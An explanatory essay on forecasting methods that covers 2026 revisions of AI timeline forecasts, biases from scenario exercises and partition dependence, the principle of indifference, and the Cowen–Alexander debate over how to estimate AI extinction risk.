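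AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder about 18 months earlier. Two changed assumptions can account for nearly all of this shift. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, because newer systems had stayed on the faster recent trend and METR's new tasks made that trend steeper. He also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

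At a constant pace, the shorter doubling time cuts the wait from 43 months (April 2026 to late 2029) to about 31. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, which moves the date to roughly May 2028. This division is rough because the actual model does not assume a constant pace, but it suggests that about two-thirds of the move came from the measured trend and one-third from a judgment about what coding automation requires.

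Critics had focused on another assumption, that growth in the time horizon might be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If nine doublings remain and the first takes four months, they take 36 months at a constant pace, but about 25 if each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If doublings kept shortening at that rate, the time horizon would become infinite within 40 months. The group argued that it must eventually become infinite if AI is to outperform humans on tasks of every length. A physicist commenting on its blog replied that a time horizon of ten years would already be superhuman but still finite. In a discussion on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, one of the model's authors conceded that the data barely distinguish the two kinds of growth, and said the case for superexponential growth was mainly conceptual.

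The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), depended less on this assumption because it added forecasts that extrapolate company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

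That date is sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought the selection of participants had biased the result downwards. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. If the other estimates stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement offers limited support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Agreement between methods had also proved weak evidence in forecasts of technology costs. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January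 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

In the same update, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming none. A reader comparing an older date with a newer one may therefore be comparing forecasts made under different assumptions.

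Small changes in a forecast can also be noise. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and found they were close to Lifland's on both milestones. He said his views were not very stable on reflection.

### The November surprise

Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

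From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. He had also put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a bigger change than the dates alone suggest, because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

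Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also filtered their existing model's simulated histories to those that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Adding their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later. This filtering is a form of Bayesian updating, but it relies on histories that were very unlikely under the model, and it treats the speed-up as known.

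Suppose METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 10 per cent chance if it was not. A forecaster who initially thought there was a 4 per cent chance that it was real would raise that to 20 per cent after the report. To be much more confident, the forecaster would have to conclude that 4 per cent was too low and that something in the model was therefore wrong. Lifland and colleagues did conclude this, but their preliminary search for the fault found several possible causes but no firm answer.

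The speed-up itself is far from certain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Outsiders can give METR's judgment some weight, but they cannot check how it weighed evidence that it said had several plausible interpretations.

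In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasts fail when compared with real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter research tasks than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicted. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released enough detail. His finding and METR's could both be right if the companies differ, or if AI can speed up research while people still divide it into short tasks.

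Some observers accepted the direction of the November revision but not its size. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that others were overreacting. He also thought that many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier, when the companies first described their own acceleration. If he is right, the size of the November revision owes as much to forecasters' earlier failure to update as to the strength of METR's evidence.

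The group could report the probability of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 in every update, with the same definition and the same assumption of no slowdown, so that others can test its revisions for excess movement. But if companies or governments slow development before the end of 2027, the November forecast may be impossible to grade, because it assumes no slowdown. Whether they will is mostly a political question, and Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a much worse record on politics than on capabilities.

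## Why imagining more futures makes each seem likelier

The speed-up that METR reported was unlikely under the AI Futures Project's models. People often try to prevent surprises like this by imagining more futures. Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence, and Tetlock tried the exercises on his political experts.

### Canada and Japan

Tetlock ran one exercise on the possible break-up of Canada and another on the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts started with the general idea of a break-up and then considered particular sequences of events. In one sequence, Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta looks to the United States.

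Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, according to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, an essay on this part of Tetlock's book. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never took place.

LeCompte reports that the effect was larger for experts than for well-informed outsiders, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and largest for foxes working on their own specialty. Specialists probably have more material for building a convincing story, and hedgehogs dismiss stories that don't fit their theory.

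The two groups also responded differently when Tetlock pointed out the error. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their earlier probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had developed during the exercise. The table shows the difference for an imaginary expert whose total rises to 158 per cent:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
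| Canada stays united | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Wider break-up | 10% | 32% | 20% |

A hedgehog would return to the first column of figures, and a fox would end up near the last. The fox's probabilities add up correctly again, but its estimate of the chance that Canada loses at least one province has risen from 30 to 50 per cent without any new evidence about Canada.

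Imagining scenarios distorted the totals, but it is less certain that it made the forecasts less accurate, and LeCompte describes the evidence for that as limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to look harmful, though the same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have looked very successful. But probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens. If the experts had thought of good reasons to expect a break-up, they should have lowered their probability for a united Canada.

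### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, when the alternative is A, is its share of the total:

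judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A)

Splitting a description into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can remind people of cases they had overlooked or make those cases stand out more. Support theory therefore assumes that unpacking never reduces support and often increases it. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an experiment in which people gave "homicide" a lower probability as a cause of death than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two cover the same deaths.

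Suppose a forecaster is judging whether a direct air capture plant will capture carbon dioxide for less than $100 a tonne before 2035. Success has a support of 2 and failure a support of 8, so the probability of success is 20 per cent. The forecaster then imagines three routes to success (cheap energy, mass production and a new material), with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1. Three causes of failure (high energy prices, the end of subsidies and a cheaper rival method) have a support of 4 each.

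| What the forecaster has unpacked | Support for success | Support for failure | Judged probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Only success | 3.5 | 8 | 30% |
| Only failure | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both | 3.5 | 12 | 23% |

A workshop on how air capture could become cheap would raise the forecast by half, and one on how air capture could fail would lower the forecast by more than a quarter. Covering both in similar detail leaves the forecast close to where it began.

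With only two cases, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, because each is a share of the same total. The excess appears when people judge three or more cases one at a time. Suppose a forecaster considers four cases, "before 2035", "2035 to 2049", "2050 or later" and "never", and each has a support of 2 on its own. While judging one, the forecaster lumps the other three together as "anything else", and their combined support shrinks from 6 to 4. Each case then gets 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 33 per cent, for a total of 133 per cent. If the lumped cases had a support of only 3, the total would be 160 per cent, about as high as the Canadian average. Tetlock similarly suggests that people find it harder to keep the other possibilities in view as the stories become more vivid.

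Random error can also push totals above 100 per cent. Suppose people weigh the evidence correctly on average, except that each piece has a chance d of ending up on the wrong side. An event with probability p then gets an average judgment of (1 − 2d)p + d, and the judgments for n separate cases add up to

1 + (n − 2)d

The errors cancel out when there are two cases, but with eight cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, the probabilities add up to 160 per cent. This explanation does not depend on vivid stories, but it accounts for why the experts' totals rose from near 100 per cent to so far above it only if the exercise also gave them more cases to judge.

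Unpacking can also lower a judgment. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. For some students the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and for others an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across the set of questions, the average answer was 56 per cent with no example, 57 per cent with a typical one and 45 per cent with an untypical one. The untypical examples lowered estimates only when they were part of the question, and having students memorise them beforehand made no difference.

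Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add up support when thinking about frequencies or reasons, but average it when judging resemblance. If a forecaster averaged a believable route to air capture with a support of 2 and a far-fetched one with a support of 0.5, the result would be 1.25, and the probability of success would fall from 20 to about 14 per cent. So a bare list of strange possibilities may make a category seem less likely. But Tetlock's participants built a story for each possibility, which gave them reasons to believe it.

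### Missing branches and equal shares

A forecaster who imagines too few futures makes a different mistake, which is to give too little probability to the ones left out. Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people trees of four to eight branches for the event "a car fails to start" and asked them to estimate the share of failures in each branch. Every tree had a branch for all other problems, so when a tree left out major causes, people should have added the share for those causes to that branch. Experienced mechanics added only about half of it, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

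*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirms that people who know more about a subject are less prone to this error but still make it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for it. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the named branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust can be sensible if a competent engineer drew the tree, but it is less so for a list of ways a new technology might develop, because nobody has seen enough cases to know what the list should contain.

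Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch received more total weight when they split it in two. Support theory attributes this to unpacking. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer another explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They found that people tend to spread probability too evenly across the cases the analyst has listed. They call this partition dependence, where a partition is a way of dividing all possible outcomes into separate cases. In their account, people start by giving every listed case the same probability, much as the principle of indifference recommends for someone with no evidence, and then adjust too little for what they know.

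*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the cases are equally likely. In a simple version with n cases,

judged probability = w × considered probability + (1 − w) × 1/n

where the considered probability is the one the person's evidence supports, and w is the weight the person gives it. Suppose w is 0.7 and the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that air capture beats $100 before 2035. If the analyst offers only "before 2035" and "not before 2035", the judged probability is 0.07 + 0.15, or 22 per cent. If the analyst splits the later period into four cases, so that there are five in all, it is 0.07 + 0.06, or 13 per cent. The forecaster knows the same things about air capture both times.

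Leaving out branches and giving each branch an equal share of the probability can therefore push the forecast for the same future in opposite directions. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds the cheap plant, for one of three reasons: a better method replaces it, subsidies end, or nobody finds enough safe storage for the carbon dioxide. Everything else an analyst might overlook has a combined 2 per cent chance.

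One analyst lists three periods in which the plant might arrive, plus "other", which should get 12 per cent. If the forecasters transfer only half of the missing share, as the mechanics did, "other" gets 7 per cent and the three reasons effectively get 5. A second analyst lists each reason as a separate case, which makes seven cases in all. With w at 0.7, the three reasons together get

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 3/7 = 0.20

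The chance that the plant is never built is 5 per cent on one list and 20 per cent on the other. A forecaster who notices that a short list has hidden some futures, and writes a separate story for each of them, can easily raise the estimate from 5 to 20 per cent.

Both effects can act on the same branch. "Other" is a listed case, so the drift towards equal shares should raise the probability people give it, while forgetting what it contains should lower that probability. In the car experiment people still rated it much too low, which suggests that forgetting had the stronger effect there.

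### What scenario training achieved

Scenarios remain one of the few ways to discover that a list of possible futures is too short. They can also correct memory. LeCompte reports that experts remembered their old forecasts more accurately after working through scenarios based on actual past conditions, although exercises on how history might have gone differently again produced probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent.

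In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested whether training people to use scenarios improves their forecasts. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the tournament's first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

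The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Unlike Tetlock's exercises, it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability course taught them to look up base rates, average several estimates, extend past trends and watch for overconfidence.

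Both courses made forecasts more accurate, and probability training helped more. The difference between the courses was large enough that chance alone would produce one like it less than 3 per cent of the time. The volunteers worked alone, worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. Averaging the Brier scores of the three arrangements equally, for questions that were open for at least a month, gives:

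| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for an event happening and for it not happening, so these scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters were still working out what might happen, while probability training helped throughout.

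A later analysis weakens the evidence for a gap between the courses. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) looked only at first-year volunteers who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent, with no significant difference between them. With only 384 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference. Probability training may also have been most useful to people who could see or discuss others' forecasts. The project combined the two courses in its second year, so it never repeated the comparison.

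In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts based on comparison classes (groups of similar past cases) were more accurate than the rest, while those that relied on thinking about wildcards and accidents were not. Forecasters chose which principles to use for each question, so this does not prove that looking up past cases made forecasts more accurate.

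The tournament could not test whether scenarios reveal futures nobody had listed, which is the main argument for using them. The organisers wrote the questions and supplied the possible answers, usually yes or no, and questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. A forecaster who imagined an important event that no question covered got no credit for it. The results support teaching people to use scenarios carefully on short-range questions, but they provide little evidence about whether a scenario exercise would improve a list of possible technologies for 2050.

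### Correcting the probabilities

Forecasters can still benefit from scenarios if they use them to list the possible cases and then estimate the probabilities separately. They should first check whether the cases overlap. "Cheap energy" and "mass production" could both happen, so their probabilities may correctly add up to more than the chance that air capture becomes cheap. If the cases don't overlap and together cover every possibility, a total above 100 per cent is a mistake.

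The obvious correction is to divide every probability by the total, but this can make a forecast worse. In the Canadian example, adding the squared errors for the three outcomes gives the expert a Brier score of 0.37 after the exercise if Canada stays united. Dividing by 1.58 raises it to 0.38. Subtracting the same amount from each probability, here about 19 percentage points, lowers it to 0.26. In general, equal subtraction improves this score by

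excess² ÷ number of cases

which is 0.58² ÷ 3, or 0.11, whichever outcome occurs. But neither correction gets back to the 0.14 that the expert would have scored before the exercise. Subtraction can also leave an unlikely future with a probability of zero or less, so a forecaster who cares about rare outcomes should use a bad total as a reason to judge the cases again.

Judging broad cases before narrow ones prevents much of the problem. A forecaster can first give air capture a 20 per cent chance of getting below $100 before 2035, then divide that chance among the routes. If cheap energy accounts for half of it, mass production for 30 per cent and a new material for 20 per cent, the routes get 10, 6 and 4 per cent. Adding detail to one route can then raise its probability only by lowering the other two, because the total is fixed. The broad judgment needs an anchor too, because the tendency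 to give each case an equal share pulls a choice between two cases towards 50 per cent. A base rate can provide that anchor, which may partly explain why probability training worked. If separate estimates for the routes add up to 35 per cent, the forecaster should also check whether the original 20 per cent overlooked a route.

Asking the same question under two partitions reveals how much the list is affecting the answers. In the earlier example, "before 2035" got 22 per cent as one of two cases and 13 per cent as one of five. Its equal share fell by 30 percentage points and the judgment fell by 9, so the equal shares have a weight of 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3. Removing them from the first answer gives

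(0.22 − 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7 = 0.10

This is the probability the evidence supported. The calculation works only if the weight is the same for both lists and people don't repeat their first answer. An analyst can prevent repetition by giving each list to a different group of similar experts, although the groups may disagree for other reasons. If the two answers are far apart, the analyst should report both.

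Every list also needs an "other" category, the catch-all hypothesis. The car experiment shows that including this category is not enough, so forecasters should estimate its probability before they see the finished list and write down a few things it might contain. If they later list one of these separately, they should take its probability from "other" first. They should leave some probability in "other" even after they run out of examples, because the mechanics had all seen cars fail for the missing reasons and still gave those reasons too little probability.

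## What follows from having no idea

All these corrections assume that the forecaster's evidence supports some probability, and that a list of cases distorts the forecaster's judgment of it. A forecaster with no evidence has no such probability to correct towards. The oldest rule for this situation is the principle of indifference. If exactly one of n cases must be true, and there is no reason to favour any of them, each gets a probability of 1/n. In the experiments on partition dependence, people's judgments were biased towards these same equal probabilities.

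### Equal shares

The principle of indifference works well for a die, which has six similar faces. That similarity is a fact about the die, so anyone who relies on it is using evidence. A technology's arrival date has no equivalent set of similar outcomes to count.

If a forecaster knows nothing about when a technology will arrive and gives each possible case equal probability, the forecast depends on how the cases are divided. If the two cases are arrival within a century or not, arrival within a century gets 50 per cent. If the forecaster assumes that the technology will arrive within the century and asks in which decade, each decade gets 10 per cent. Adding "later or never" as an eleventh case gives each decade 9 per cent and arrival within a century 91 per cent. If the two cases are arrival within ten years or not, the first decade alone gets 50 per cent.

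A finer partition does not solve the problem, because a quantity can have more than one natural scale. Take a direct air capture plant whose cost has to fall from $600 to $100 a tonne, which is a fall of 1.79 in log cost. Suppose the forecaster knows only that log cost falls at a steady rate between 0.02 and 0.20 a year (roughly 2 to 18 per cent). The wait is 1.79 divided by the rate, so it lies between about 9 and 90 years. The chance of reaching $100 within 30 years depends on what gets the equal shares:

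| Equal probability for | Chance of $100 within 30 years |
|---|---|
| Equal ranges of the yearly rate | 78% |
| Equal ranges of the waiting time | 26% |
| Equal ranges of the logarithm of either | 52% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a real example of such a pair from climate science: how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls out. Each is the inverse of the other, and both describe essentially the same feature of the climate. The article also sets out an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that no single probability distribution can express ignorance here. Someone who suspends judgment about a quantity should give equal ranges of it equal probability, and should also suspend judgment about its inverse. But a distribution that gives equal probability to equal ranges of one quantity gives unequal probability to equal ranges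 of the other, so it can't meet both requirements.

The usual response is to spread probability evenly over the logarithm, as in the last row. This gives the same answer for the rate and the wait, so it meets the second demand. It fails the first, because it makes a wait of 9 to 18 years as likely as one of 45 to 90. A forecaster may have good reason to think in doublings, but that is again a belief about the technology.

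Sometimes there is no obvious list of possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, accepts that the answer depends on the language used to describe the problem, and argues that the choice of language reflects some of a person's evidence. This defence is reasonable, but it means the probability did not come from ignorance alone.

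### Cowen and Alexander

These problems matter for a dispute over AI in the spring of 2023. In his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology. People at the start of printing or fossil fuels had little idea what changes would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about existential risk from AI, treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He wrote that catastrophe should not stand out, because it is a distant possibility like every other future.

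Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he too thought survival more likely than not. He complained that readers could not tell whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

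Cowen can be read as arguing that catastrophe is only one of a great many possible futures. Alexander tests this argument by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium. If someone lists 100 outcomes, only one of which has the aliens killing everyone, and treats them all as equally likely, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. Adding more harmless outcomes lowers it further. But the outcomes are not equally specific or equally likely, so the risk can't be estimated by counting them. The same method gives a 90 per cent chance of extinction if the list has nine ways the aliens could kill everyone and one entry for "they leave us alone".

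Cowen is right that any fully specified future is improbable. But many such futures include extinction, and many others include survival, so either outcome could still be likely. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but if 300,000 were sold in Leeds, there is a 30 per cent chance that the winning ticket was sold there.

Cowen's better argument is about how people come to expect a catastrophe. Destruction is easier than creation, and much easier to describe. To explain how society adapts to AI, a writer has to show how a great many changes fit together, including some that depend on things nobody has invented yet. A story of destruction can end at the disaster. Cowen therefore thinks that people who keep arguing about the future from a blank slate will become more pessimistic, and will mistake their ease in describing a catastrophe for an ability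 to predict one.

A persuasive story about how AI could cause a catastrophe may be only weak evidence that AI is very dangerous. This fits the evidence that building a story makes it seem more likely. Suppose thoughtful people would find such a story 90 per cent of the time if AI is very dangerous, and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, finding one then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.125, which raises a credence of 5 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Failing to imagine how things could go well is similarly weak evidence that they will not.

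In this form, the argument gives forecasters a reason to discount one kind of evidence and return to roughly the credence they had before they heard the story. It does not show that AI is safe, or determine whether that credence should have been 1 per cent or 30. Nor does it affect other evidence, such as tests of how AI systems behave. It also applies to Cowen's own expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

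Cowen's case for going ahead relies less on probabilities. He thought a long period of slow technological change and relative safety for Americans was ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" was not an option. This is a good answer to someone who would stop AI merely because its effects are unknown, but not to someone who thinks a slower path would be safer. His answers to the second person were that China might get ahead and that he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He also supported research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

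Alexander's own rule for ignorance also depends on the partition. He says you should give 50 per cent to a statement you are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But if a bloxor might instead be plimmish or dorric, and nothing can be more than one of these, the rule gives each of the three statements 50 per cent, and their total of 150 per cent exceeds the maximum of 100.

Alexander could reply that anyone who knows these properties exclude one another is no longer totally uncertain. But then the rule applies to almost nothing, because anyone who understands the words "AI will cause human extinction" knows something about the alternatives. Another defence is that 50 per cent is the cautious answer, because it guarantees a Brier score no worse than 0.25 and any other answer risks a worse one. But with ten mutually exclusive cases, and the squared errors added up, answering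 10 per cent for each gives the best worst-case score.

Alexander could have criticised Cowen without the rule. He mainly wanted anyone who gives a low probability to argue for it, and a probability of 50 per cent needs an argument too. He said he reached his own figure of 33 per cent by thinking about the question a lot.

### Competing base rates

Cowen's examples of printing and fire suggest another defence, which Alexander also considers. Things that kill everyone are very rare, so estimates should stay close to that low base rate unless there is a strong argument to the contrary. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites critics who point out that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and concludes that estimates of the danger from technology should start there.

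A starting probability of exactly zero could never rise, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. Humanity's record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be alive to record an extinction. A more workable version of the argument counts inventions. Alexander supposes that there have been a hundred major ones since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. He then offers a rival reference class, in which a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, from *Australopithecus* onwards, and the earlier species disappeared each time.

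Laplace's rule of succession turns such counts into probabilities. It applies the principle of indifference to the unknown rate, and after s occurrences in n cases it gives the next case a probability of

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is 1/102, or about 1 per cent, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, for the species. Alexander's friends call this exchange "reference class tennis" and refuse to take part. He concludes that choosing a base rate is as hard as answering the question any other way, because someone still has to argue that one class fits better.

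Neither class fits well. None of the earlier species designed its successor, and some may simply have evolved into it. On the other side, printing presses and fires do not pursue goals. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent of the weight to the inventions and 10 per cent to the species gets

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.10

and about nine-tenths of that comes from the species. The base rates have therefore helped to locate the disagreement. What matters is how seriously to take the idea that advanced AI resembles a rival species more than it resembles a tool, and the count of harmless inventions, however long, cannot settle that.

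The choice of base rate also determines what a lack of evidence means. If nobody has tested whether a drug cures cancer, Alexander doubts that it does, because most things don't. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors reassured people that there was "no evidence" of spread from person to person, although nobody had done the study and there was no evidence against it either.

### Separating a model from doubts about it

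Part of such a disagreement may be a misunderstanding about what a stated probability includes. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts "inside view norms", under which people report what their model of the world implies, with "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for gaps and flaws in the model that they cannot identify. Under Knightian norms, someone who cannot imagine any plausible future in which humans cooperate with aliens might still report a 10 or 30 per cent chance of it.

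Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable because the question may be a bad one. It may be ambiguous, as when someone asks whether humans will go extinct without saying whether all humans becoming digital would count. It may rest on a mistake, like asking the weight of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed in. Or the answer may be beyond the forecaster's imagination. Someone in 1823 who tried to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would probably not have thought of computer science.

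Suppose a person's model implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the person has a credence of 0.4 that the model is sound. If they would otherwise have said 1 per cent, the adjusted figure is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.37

If they would otherwise have said 50 per cent, it is 0.66. One commenter on Ngo's post observed that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if the view you fall back on is reassuring. Cowen falls back on the history of earlier technologies. Alexander does not think that history settles the matter, so the same doubts about detailed arguments leave him much more worried than Cowen.

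Ngo advises making claims that mean the same thing to listeners with either habit. A speaker who says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is describing a model, and a listener can ask about the paths. If the speaker says "My credence in catastrophe is 90 per cent", the listener may argue about whether anybody can predict the future that well. Another commenter doubted that the dispute with Cowen was a misunderstanding, since Cowen seemed to disagree about how to reason about AI. Ngo accepted that there were deep differences but was unsure how much they would matter once people discussed the details.

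For anyone who wants numbers, Ngo suggests three: the probability that a statement is true, the probability that it is false, and a remainder for Knightian uncertainty. He admits that he and others often add the remainder to "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof. Someone who assigns 30 per cent to catastrophe, 20 per cent to no catastrophe and 50 per cent to the remainder would then report a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if they think the pessimists have the burden of proof, and 80 per cent if they think the optimists do.

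### Forecasting with a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 30 to 80 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts that John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that not every argument has a probability that can be expressed as a number. In the modern version of the idea, a person's belief is a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have a precise credence in every statement. Their credences in any one statement form a range.

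A range is attractive because it can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. If a coin has landed heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses, you should give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. The principle of indifference gives the same 50 per cent for a coin you know nothing about. An imprecise forecaster gives exactly 50 per cent for the first coin and, at the extreme, everything from 0 to 100 per cent for the second.

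Defenders of single numbers reply that new evidence changes the two coins' probabilities by different amounts. By Laplace's rule, one more head takes the familiar coin from 0.5 to about 0.505 and the unknown coin from 0.5 to 0.67. Alexander argues more bluntly, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that a probability does not describe how much information its owner has and does not have to. Both replies let the forecaster use one number, provided that anyone who needs to know how firm it is can ask. Neither justifies the common preference for betting on the familiar coin, which Ellsberg's urns revealed and many supporters of imprecise probability want to allow.

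To update the set, every member applies Bayes' rule separately. Suppose the statement is that a plant will beat $100 a tonne before 2035, and each new result is three times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. The range then moves as follows:

| Starting range | After one result | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 25% to 75% | 96% to 99.6% | Above 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 3% to 99.7% | 71% to nearly 100% | 99.8% to nearly 100% |
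| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The first two forecasters end up almost certain, although they started far apart. The third learns nothing, because whatever the evidence, the set of credences still covers every value between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Removing the credences of exactly 0 and 1, which no evidence can change, does not help, because the set still contains credences as close to 0 and 1 as you like. For example, evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a credence of about one in 99,000 to only 1 per cent, and the set contains even lower starting credences.

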